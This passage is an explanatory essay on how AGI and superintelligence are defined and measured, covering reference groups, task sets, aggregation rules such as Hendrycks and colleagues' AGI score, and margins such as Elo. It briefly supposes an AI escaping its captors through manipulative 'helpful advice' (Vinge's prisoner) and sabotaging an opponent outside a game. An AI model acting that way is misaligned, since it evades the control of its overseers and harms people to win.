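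Their idealized "collective" is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. By definition, it never does worse than its best member. The idealization matters because real groups don't become more productive in proportion to their size. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that a huge increase in scientists produced no increase in recognized major advances. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between the explanations.

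Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, a group roughly the size of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work, which an ASI would have to surpass in about a year. An AI that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would not be an ASI, but Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably still be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

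Nobody can assemble such a group to test an AI. The nearest real equivalent is a problem that a whole research field has failed to solve, because an AI that solves it has outperformed everyone who worked on it. But those researchers probably number far fewer than 20,000, nobody coordinates them, and most have other work to do. Solving one such problem also doesn't show how the AI would perform in the other domains that an ASI would have to master.

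### Humans with better tools

Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their comparison to the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as textbooks, because human performance changes over time. A machine that beats today's experts might not beat their better-equipped successors. For example, a program that solves equations faster than a mathematician with pencil and paper may be no faster than one with a laptop. Genewein and colleagues also judge that experts starting from 2010 could not build an ASI within ten years and hand the task to it.

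In his 2014 book, Bostrom also tied his standard to a date by requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform the human groups of the early twenty-first century. He noted that present-day humanity might itself come close to being superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

With a fixed date, the standard falls further behind what living people can do each year. An AI in 2040 might beat the experts of 2010 but lose to those of 2040, who would have thirty more years of tools and knowledge. It would count as an ASI even though people could still compete with it. Genewein and colleagues fix no year for AGI, which they place at the median performance of "today's humans", so that standard will change over time.

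They considered another definition that needs no date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Let A be the system's score alone and B its score with human help. The system qualifies if

B ≈ A

Suppose human experts score 40 on some test, the system scores 90, and the experts and system together score 95. The system far outscores the experts, but they can still improve its work, so they aren't obsolete and the system doesn't qualify.

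Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than their main definition, possibly a much higher one, because people might keep using AI to extend their own abilities long after AI had surpassed unaided groups. Second, it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete once they could no longer add any cognitive work to a powerful ASI. Somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile. The second reason is an objection to the name, and a different name would answer it. The first is more serious, because systems that vastly outperform every unaided organization would not count as ASI under this definition.

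OpenAI CEO Sam Altman also proposed comparing AI with people who use AI, in a December 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes his "candidate definition" of superintelligence: a system that can do a better job as president of the United States, CEO of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can "even with the assistance of AI".

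Altman didn't say which AI the person may use, and the standard depends heavily on that choice. A president with access to the same system could follow its advice and do about as well as it would. The system could then win only if human involvement made the decisions worse, for instance because the president overruled good advice or took too long to act on it. Genewein and colleagues allow for this in their version by asking whether the two perform about equally. The weaker the president's AI is compared with the system, the more easily the system can win.

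Altman's other descriptions of superintelligence use different reference points. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it could make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". This compares the AI with people who have no AI, a much lower bar than people who use it. In February 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported his prediction that superintelligence could soon do a better job than top executives, including "certainly me". He didn't mention the executives having any help from AI.

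### All of humanity

The highest reference point is all of humanity combined. OpenAI has described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together, according to Fortune (2024). The company's five-tier scale of progress includes AI that can do the "work of an organization", but Fortune could not tell where on the scale ASI belonged. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* similarly describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can.

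This rules out any AI that a single country, or even a single laboratory, could match. But "all humans put together" can mean either humanity as it actually works or an ideally coordinated humanity. Humanity as it actually works is badly coordinated and has never devoted itself to one problem, so on many tasks it would lose to a good laboratory. An ideally coordinated humanity would do far better, but it would leave most problems to a few thousand well-chosen experts, who would get in each other's way less than eight billion people would. It would then be much the same as Genewein and colleagues' collective, which already recruits from the entire population. That collective and an ideally coordinated humanity differ mainly on tasks where millions of extra people would help, such as recording every bird species in every town on Earth.

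If all humans may use all their tools, those tools include the AI being tested, so the comparison has the same problem as Altman's.

### Choosing a favorable comparison

Someone who says only that an AI is "better than humans" can decide afterwards which humans they meant. That choice can change a result considerably, as the bar exam shows. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely reported to have scored in the 90th percentile.

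According to the newsletter One Useful Thing, a later analysis found several problems with the comparison and put GPT-4 in the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. These figures are consistent if about 60% of candidates passed, since GPT-4 would then have beaten the 40% who failed and nearly half of the rest.

At the 90th percentile, GPT-4's bar exam answers would just meet the cutoff for Expert on Morris and colleagues' scale. If only people who pass the exam count as having the skill, the same answers rank at the 48th percentile, just short of Competent.

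A claim can also combine a demanding reference point with a much easier requirement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and tests a broad range of cognitive abilities. The claim that Aguilera Briones tested refers to the same adult, but only on "many" cognitive tasks. This combination makes the claim persuasive, but "many tasks" can leave out everything the AI does badly.

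Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations, regulation and public research priorities. He compares a definition written by a company that profits from it to a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it, which would be suspect whatever its technical merits. The company's interest doesn't by itself make the definition wrong. Altman's changing descriptions don't show that he chose them for advantage, and he gave them in interviews and talks, where people often speak loosely.

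A skeptic who wants to deny that an AI is impressive can likewise always compare it with the best specialist in each field. Naming the reference point in advance prevents both sides from choosing whichever comparison suits them.

### One system, four reference points

A hypothetical AI performs every cognitive task as well as a person at the 99.5th percentile of those who have the skill. It works at human speed, and its owner runs only one copy.

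| Reference point | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical worker | Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Passes easily |
| Percentiles of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues' levels | Exceptional AGI, one level below superintelligence |
| Best individuals | Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence | Fails, because in a field of 200,000 people about 1,000 are at least as good |
| Large organization | Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Fails, because one copy can't match 200,000 years of expert work |

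Bostrom's 2014 definition gives no clear answer. The AI greatly exceeds typical humans in virtually all domains, but it doesn't exceed the best ones.

The result for the large organization could change if the owner ran 50,000 copies. The copies might well beat 20,000 human experts, most of whom would be less skilled than each copy, on work that splits into many parts, such as checking a huge body of software for errors. Extra copies would help much less on a problem that depends on one exceptional idea, because they would all have the same knowledge and blind spots, and the best human in the group would be better than any copy.

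## Which tasks, and how results across tasks become one verdict

An AI that performs every task at the 99.5th percentile is fairly easy to compare with people, because it has no weak spots. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, so whether one is smarter than humans depends on which tasks count and how the results are combined into one verdict. Definitions usually describe the tasks in a short phrase and give little detail on how to combine the results.

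### Four phrases for the task set

"Virtually all domains" appears in many definitions of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book limits it to domains "of interest", but doesn't specify whose interest counts. Genewein and colleagues use a broader version, "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", which taken literally includes physical skills such as carpentry and ballet. They probably mainly mean intellectual work, since they exclude forecasts about general robotics from their discussion. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, explicitly require an ASI's "cognitive abilities" to surpass those of people in virtually all domains.

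A domain also contains many tasks. Mathematics, for example, includes proving theorems, choosing questions worth asking and explaining the answers. An AI might be better than anyone at proving theorems but mediocre at explaining answers, so anyone counting the domains where it is ahead first has to decide whether mathematics is one of them.

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which covers paid work such as nursing and bricklaying but not unpaid work like raising one's own children. "Most" could mean most jobs, most working hours or most wages. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the phrase to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is much stricter than a bare majority. If wages are the measure, the task set also changes as AI improves. Once AI makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller share of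 economically valuable work, so being good at it counts for less.

"Essentially all cognitive tasks" is close to Aguirre's wording for full AGI. The AI Futures Project writes "virtually all cognitive tasks" when it defines an AI at least as good as top experts. Both phrases include unpaid mental work, such as playing chess or planning a family holiday. Neither sets an exact limit on exceptions. On a list of 1,000 tasks, an AI could fail ten if "essentially all" means 99%, and fifty if it means 95%.

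Yudkowsky and Soares's "a wide range of tricky tasks" is the loosest of the four, because a wide range can still omit whatever an AI does badly. The word "tricky" means a machine can't qualify by outperforming people only at routine work, but tasks that are tricky for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa. Folding laundry, for example, is easy for most adults but has been very hard for robots.

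| Phrase | Physical work | Social work | Work judged by taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtually all domains" | Counts only if "domains" covers more than cognitive performance | Counts | Counts |
| "Most economically valuable work" | Counts | Counts if somebody pays for it | Counts if somebody pays for it |
| "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | Only the thinking involved counts | Counts | Counts |
| "A wide range of tricky tasks" | Unclear | Counts as far as it involves solving problems | Probably counts for little, since the definition concerns solving problems and finding out what is true |

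### Physical, social and taste-dependent work

The treatment of physical work can halve an AI's score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues propose an "AGI score" that leaves out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. They began with a psychological theory of human abilities and, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), dropped six physical or sensory domains from it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but treats the body as central to human cognition, and uses the formula

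G = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

An AI with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 100% on the AGI score and 50% on this one.

The word "cognitive" doesn't clearly separate mental work from physical work. A surgeon needs a diagnosis, a plan and steady hands, and an AI might supply only the first two. Even Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery includes moving a mouse pointer quickly.

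Social skill is harder to isolate because so many other tasks involve it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give it a separate domain, but test empathy as part of common sense, the reading of facial expressions as part of vision, and the ability to work out what others believe as part of reasoning. That last ability is worth 2 points out of 100, so an AI that lacked it could in principle score 98%. If tasks were weighted by wages, social skill would count for far more, since teachers, managers and salespeople all depend on it.

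Novels, songs and interior design cannot be scored against an answer key. Evaluators can ask people which of two stories they prefer without revealing who wrote them. But critics and ordinary readers may choose differently, and then even who counts as the best human novelist depends on whom the evaluators ask.

Some work is also valuable partly because a human does it. Todd excludes such tasks, giving certain types of art as an example, much as Grace's survey of AI researchers excluded jury service. Excluding them is reasonable, since no machine can produce a portrait painted by a human. But the exclusion is easy to abuse, because a developer could explain any defeat by saying that people simply prefer work done by people. Hiding the author's identity helps to test that explanation, because if readers still prefer the human's novel, the AI has lost on quality.

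### Four aggregation rules

Suppose the judges have agreed on five tasks and can score each from 0 to 100. All the scores below are invented. The all-rounder is the living person with the best average across the five tasks, and each specialist is the best person at one of them.

| Task | AI | Best all-rounder | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 98 | 75 | 95 |
| Programming | 97 | 75 | 94 |
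| Medical diagnosis | 95 | 80 | 92 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 75 | 93 |
| Writing fiction | 40 | 70 | 96 |
| Average | 80 | 75 | 94 |

Write a_i for the AI's score on task *i*, h_i for the human score and w_i for the weight of the task, with the weights adding up to 1. Four common rules for deciding whether the AI is ahead are then:

- Weighted average: the sum of w_i × a_i is greater than the sum of w_i × h_i.
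- Share of tasks won: a_i is greater than h_i on a large enough share of the tasks, here more than half.
- Worst task: the AI's lowest score is higher than the humans' lowest score.
- Every task: a_i is greater than h_i on all of them.

| Rule | AI against the all-rounder | AI against the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | Ahead, 80 to 75 | Behind, 80 to 94 |
| Share of tasks won | Ahead, 3 of 5 | Ahead, 3 of 5 |
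| Worst task | Behind, 40 to 70 | Behind, 40 to 92 |
| Every task | Fails on two tasks | Fails on two tasks |

A company could truthfully announce that this AI beats the world's best specialists at most of the tasks, while a critic could truthfully reply that it isn't superhuman even compared with one versatile person, because it can't negotiate or write as well as that person can.

The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If fiction counts for 40% of the average and the other four tasks for 15% each, the AI's average falls to 70 and the all-rounder's only to about 74. When the other four tasks share the remaining weight equally, the AI is ahead only if fiction counts for less than about 31%, even though its abilities are the same whatever the weights. The weights can also change which person the AI is compared with, because "the best all-round person" is whoever has the highest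 average under the chosen weights.

An average also requires a common scale, on which a point in fiction is worth as much as a point in mathematics. Counting wins avoids this, since the judges only need to know who did better at each task. But a count doesn't reflect the size of a defeat, so the AI could score 0 for fiction and still win three tasks out of five. The count also depends on how the judges divide up the work. If they split programming into websites and databases, and the AI wins both, it has won four tasks out of six.

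Thresholds higher than one half reduce these problems but don't remove them. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). An AI could meet that threshold while failing any two of the tasks, however badly.

The worst-task and every-task rules are both strict, but they can give different verdicts. If the AI scored 72 for both negotiation and fiction, its lowest score would be above the all-rounder's 70, so it would pass the worst-task rule. It would still fail the every-task rule, because the all-rounder scores 75 for negotiation.

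Yudkowsky's 2016 definition of superintelligence uses the every-task rule, except for games like tic-tac-toe. Under this rule, judges don't have to choose how to weight the tasks, but adding tests makes it harder to pass, even if the AI is just as capable. An AI with a 99% chance of beating its opponent on each of 100 independent tests wins all of them only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Definitions that use "virtually all" allow a few unlucky losses but rarely specify how many.

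### One person or a team of specialists

Like Good's "any man however clever", the phrase "top humans" can mean one all-round person or a composite team of specialists. The decathlon shows how much these standards differ. In 2018 the French decathlete Kevin Mayer set a world record of 9,126 points across the ten events, but his result in each event was worse than the specialists' world record.

| Event | Mayer in 2018 | Specialists' world record at the time |
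|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 10.55 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| Long jump | 7.80 meters | 8.95 meters |
| High jump | 2.05 meters | 2.45 meters |
| Javelin | 71.90 meters | 98.48 meters |
| 1,500 meters | 4 min 36.11 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

Fatigue explains part of the difference, because a decathlete completes all ten events in two days and runs the 1,500 meters last.

The decathlon's official formulas turn times and distances into points. A team of specialists who each equaled the world record of the time would have scored more than 12,500. An athlete who earned 1,000 points in each event would total 10,000, far above Mayer's record, but would lose all ten events to the specialists. An AI could likewise be better overall than every human without being the best at anything.

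The purpose of the comparison should determine which of these opponents to use. Todd points out that companies fill most jobs with people who specialize in them, so specialists are the right opponents for a forecast about employment. The all-rounder is a better opponent for testing the claim that a machine is smarter than any individual, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares define smarter-than-human AI.

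The specialists are also at a disadvantage when a task needs more than one of them. The table of five tasks doesn't show this because each specialist works alone on a single task. A dispute over a medical contract, for example, may require both a doctor and a negotiator, who have to explain things to each other that a single mind would already know.

The AI side can also combine several systems. In September 2026, within days of the claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it. The AGI Society cautions that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. If a company picks its best model for each task, it is testing a team of models and should compare the results with those of a human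 team.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score

The AGI score is an example of a weighted average, with ten domains worth 10% each. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues based the score's structure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests are related. The examples in the table below cover only a small part of each domain.

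| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a short list of made-up words in order | 2 | 4 |
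| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but set no fixed questions. Anyone can grade a system on the tasks with the best tests available, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

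The score can't show that an AI is smarter than humans. A system that does mathematics as well as a proficient adult gets 10 points, the same as one that proves theorems no mathematician could. Hendrycks and colleagues set this ceiling because they wanted to measure what an educated individual can do, not the combined skills of all educated people. The ceiling also prevents superhuman mathematics from making up for poor vision.

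*A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both now old, and its website still listed only those two models in August 2026. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better, especially on memory, when run with software that lets it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

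Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that an AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His forecast accompanies *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, in which Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. An AI that scores 95% could still have a serious gap, because it could reach that score with full marks in nine domains and only half marks for storing memories.

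### Criticism of the equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that all ten abilities matter equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

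Reynolds would weight each ability by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people and how much the other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights give 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% to working memory, and 12% to reading and writing combined. Vision and hearing get 8% each, the two kinds of long-term memory 7% each, and speed 6%.

Applying these weights to the published results raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. The increase for GPT-5 is odd because Reynolds's criticism begins with the kind of failure GPT-5 shows. His weights give less importance to memory storage, which he considers essential, than equal weights do, and more to the subjects GPT-5 is good at. He presents the weights as a starting point and recommends publishing the totals under both weightings so that readers can see whether the choice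 matters.

No choice of weights would fully answer his objection. If memory storage has weight *w*, an AI that stores nothing and is perfect at everything else scores 1 − *w*, which is 90% with equal weights and 93% with Reynolds's. The score would fall below one half only if memory storage counted for more than all the other domains together.

Dividing abilities into domains implicitly weights them. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval separately, which gives long-term memory 20% of the total. Reynolds notes that the underlying theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If they are combined into one domain, GPT-5 scores 20% in it and averages about 61% across the nine domains. The worst-task rule would then give GPT-5 a score of 20% instead of 0%.

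### Whether one very low score should cancel the rest

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison suggests judging an AI by its worst domain, but they add up the scores from all domains. They acknowledge that an AI with a total of 90% and a score of zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

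Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter rule. It uses the generalized mean, a formula that includes the ordinary average and the worst-task score as special cases:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

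Fourati starts from a slightly higher published total of 58% for GPT-5. He gets 16% with the geometric mean, 0% with the harmonic mean and 24% with his own measure, which gives GPT-4 7%. Depending on the method, GPT-5 therefore looks more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there, though the underlying results hardly differ.

The lower figures depend heavily on how the formula handles a zero. One zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice, its geometric mean would have been about 39% instead of 16%. A rule this sensitive near zero requires very accurate measurement of the abilities a system barely has. Combining the two memory domains has a larger effect, raising GPT-5's geometric mean to about 54%.

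Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the percentages come from different tests with no common scale, and the match depends on how hard the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles happen to be.

His main argument, that human abilities depend on one another, is better. A person with very little working memory also reasons badly, and an average that treats the ten domains as interchangeable misses this. But the dependence is much stronger for some abilities than for others. A deaf historian might score zero for auditory processing and so get a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that the historian lacks general intelligence. By contrast, someone who could not form new memories would struggle with almost any job. A zero in one domain should reduce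 the credit for other domains only to the extent that they depend on the missing ability.

That is partly an empirical matter, because AI systems can sometimes work around a gap. A model that stores no memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that rereading doesn't scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated context. Reynolds suggests retesting a system after a delay, without such aids. If its reasoning score drops from 70% to 30% overnight, the first result measured something temporary. But people rely on notebooks and search engines too, and what an AI can do without its aids may be quite different from what it can do at work.

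Judges could avoid the dispute by using whole jobs as the tasks. An AI that can't remember last week will do badly at a two-month project, and its low score will reflect how much that gap matters. If they test separate abilities instead, as the AGI score does, they could require a minimum score in every domain before averaging the scores, as some professional exams do. GPT-5 would have scored below a 50% minimum in five of the ten domains.

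Neither approach is suitable for deciding whether an AI is dangerous, since a dangerous AI may lack many human skills. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They note that strategically important systems like this may arrive before AGI.

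## How far above humans: margins and scales

An AI can beat humans under one of these rules by a little or a lot, and definitions of superintelligence nearly always require a large lead. Good wrote "far surpass", Bostrom "greatly exceeds", and Yudkowsky and Soares "vastly outstrips", but none of these phrases includes a number. Some writers have tried to be more precise by naming levels of performance above human level, and others by choosing a unit to measure the lead in.

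### Levels within one domain

In his 2016 wiki entry, Yudkowsky sorted performance in a single domain into five levels. A weakly superhuman system is better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system is better than all humans by a significant margin. A longer scale has eight levels, and most of its examples come from chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
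|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its human operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is weaker but makes some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI wins sometimes and loses sometimes | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI does as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
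| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the AI's performance | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is ahead by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that people don't understand | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

The label depends on the opponent as well as the machine, since the home program of 1991 would have been infrahuman against a master. "Superhuman" is stricter here than in ordinary use, because the machine must always win. Deep Blue lost a game in its 1997 match, so it was not yet superhuman in this sense.

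Go masters used to think they were one or two stones weaker than a perfect player. After playing AlphaGo, they raised the estimate to three or four. A stone here is a free extra move that the weaker player gets at the start of the game to make the contest even. Handicaps are a natural way to express a margin because they show how big an advantage a human needs to have an even chance against the machine.

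### When human advice stops helping

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives a fuller definition of "efficient". An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. It can still be wrong in ways you can't predict. For example, a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could work that out, so could the AI, and it would correct the estimate.

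Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% move in a large American company's share price a month ahead. Arbital applies the same standard to actions. An efficient agent's plan serves the agent's own goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. So if you can see a plan that would serve such an AI's goals better than the one somebody predicts it will follow, you have reason to doubt the prediction.

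The ladder puts chess programs at about this level in 2016, when human-program teams were starting to lose to programs playing alone. By Arbital's standard the programs had not reached it, because a very strong player with hours to think might still find a better move. The two tests can give different results. A grandmaster who corrects one real mistake but overrules ninety-nine good moves makes the program play worse overall, despite having found one of its errors.

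A system can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. Suppose the best expert solves 300 of 1,000 problems and an AI solves 990, but anyone can see in advance that it will fail the ten problems of one kind. The AI is far ahead, yet human advice would still raise its score to 1,000. Some Go programs that are much stronger than any professional have had blind spots of this sort. An AI can also be efficient without being ahead. Nobody can improve on a perfect tic-tac-toe program, but a careful child can play just as well.

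Yudkowsky thinks that calling a system superintelligent should almost always imply that it is efficient relative to every person and group of people. Skeptics can therefore challenge the claim by finding a single error that people can reliably predict. Companies easily fail this test. Their share prices often jump when they fire a chief executive whom many investors had considered a mistake for years.

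A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that the threshold matters much. The commenter thinks neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes better than people in every way, so efficiency is enough to produce many important effects but is required for almost none of them. Someone replying concedes that people often assume efficiency when they don't need to, but defends the concept as an answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to make a mistake that a human can already see.

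The commenter is right about the threshold, since an AI with one silly, predictable flaw could still transform science. Efficiency shows that people have nothing left to add, much like the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected, but it doesn't show how far ahead the AI is.

### Tasks with low ceilings

On some tasks, no system can be far ahead of people. The largest possible lead is

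largest lead = best possible score − best human score

People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program has no room to be better than them. Checkers leaves more room, but even a perfect program can't beat a person who makes no losing mistakes, because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real-world game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. It could not play the game itself better than a human can, but it could gain an advantage by acting outside the game. The possible margin over humans therefore depends on the conditions of the comparison, including what counts as cheating.

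Tests have ceilings too. If the best experts score 96 out of 100, no AI can lead them by more than four points. One remedy is to compare errors instead of scores. An AI that scores 99 is only three points ahead, but it makes a quarter as many errors.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts and also to climb two steps above the AGI level. In one version, each step divides the distance to a perfect score by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2.72, a system that starts at 0.90 must reach about 0.963 and then 0.986. The definition therefore sets the size of the lead over an AGI, but not over people.

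### Faster minds and better minds

A machine may surpass humans by thinking faster or by thinking better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the first "weak superhumanity" and the second "strong superhumanity". Weak superhumanity is unrelated to Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman", which describes how reliably a system wins.

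To show what speed alone could do, Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free. But he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

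Speed is easier to measure than quality. Time has units and a true zero, so one system can meaningfully be called a million times faster than another. But a faster mind of the same quality has an advantage only on tasks that the slower mind could eventually finish.

Bostrom's 2014 book makes a similar distinction. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence, his third kind, is made up of many smaller minds. Some definitions accept any of these advantages. For example, a system could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for an ASI largely through speed and numbers.

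Chalmers treats speed as independent of intelligence, so on his account running a mind faster doesn't make it more intelligent. He calls smarter-than-human AI "AI+" and superintelligence "AI++", and suggests that AI++ should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The distance from mouse to human is enormous but hard to apply to a test. Mice can't do algebra at all, rather than doing it badly. If the distance consists mainly of abilities that mice lack completely, an AI++ would need abilities that humans lack completely, and better results on human tests wouldn't show that it had them. Chalmers acknowledges that his terms make sense only if the intelligence of different systems can be compared, and he assumes a single measure of intelligence for simplicity.

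### Putting a number on the lead

Chess players measure leads in Elo points. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points raises it to about 0.91.

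Suppose Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, plays an engine rated 3600. The 718-point difference gives him an expected score of about 0.016 per game, or about 1.6 points over 100 games, for example by drawing three and losing the rest. An amateur rated 2000 would do even worse against Carlsen, scoring about 0.6 points over 100 games. The Elo gap between this engine and the champion is therefore smaller than the gap between the champion and a good amateur.

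The engine's rating is only an illustration. Engine ratings come mainly from games against other engines, so a one-point gap on their list may not mean the same difference in strength as a one-point gap on the human list. Elo also uses a single number per player to predict the result of every pairing, which fails when an opponent knows how to exploit a particular weakness.

Most work has no winner or loser, so *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares average scores instead. However, a small lead can pass its standardized margin if the test has enough tasks. Dividing the lead by the plain standard deviation of the task-by-task gaps would fix this, but the result would still depend on how consistent the lead is as well as how large.

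The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an ASI as an AI whose lead over the best humans is "2x greater" than the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A formula in the notes shows that "2x greater" means twice as large, not three times.

In that version, a lower milestone called "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, only had to be at least as good as top experts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still forecast ASI and TED-AI separately in August. By November the project was describing TED-AI as "better than" top experts, without specifying by how much.

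In defining ASI, the forecasters also imagine placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, at a quality that meets the margin.

To measure the margin, they start with the share of people that the AI outperforms. They imagine drawing an endless supply of people from the same population, as if from parallel Earths, and use a normal curve to convert the share into a number of standard deviations above the median, *s*. The requirement is then

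s_AI − s_top = 2 × (s_top − s_median)

Since s_median is zero, s_AI has to be three times s_top. If the best human is one in a million, s_top is about 4.75 and the AI must reach about 14.3. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would be that good.

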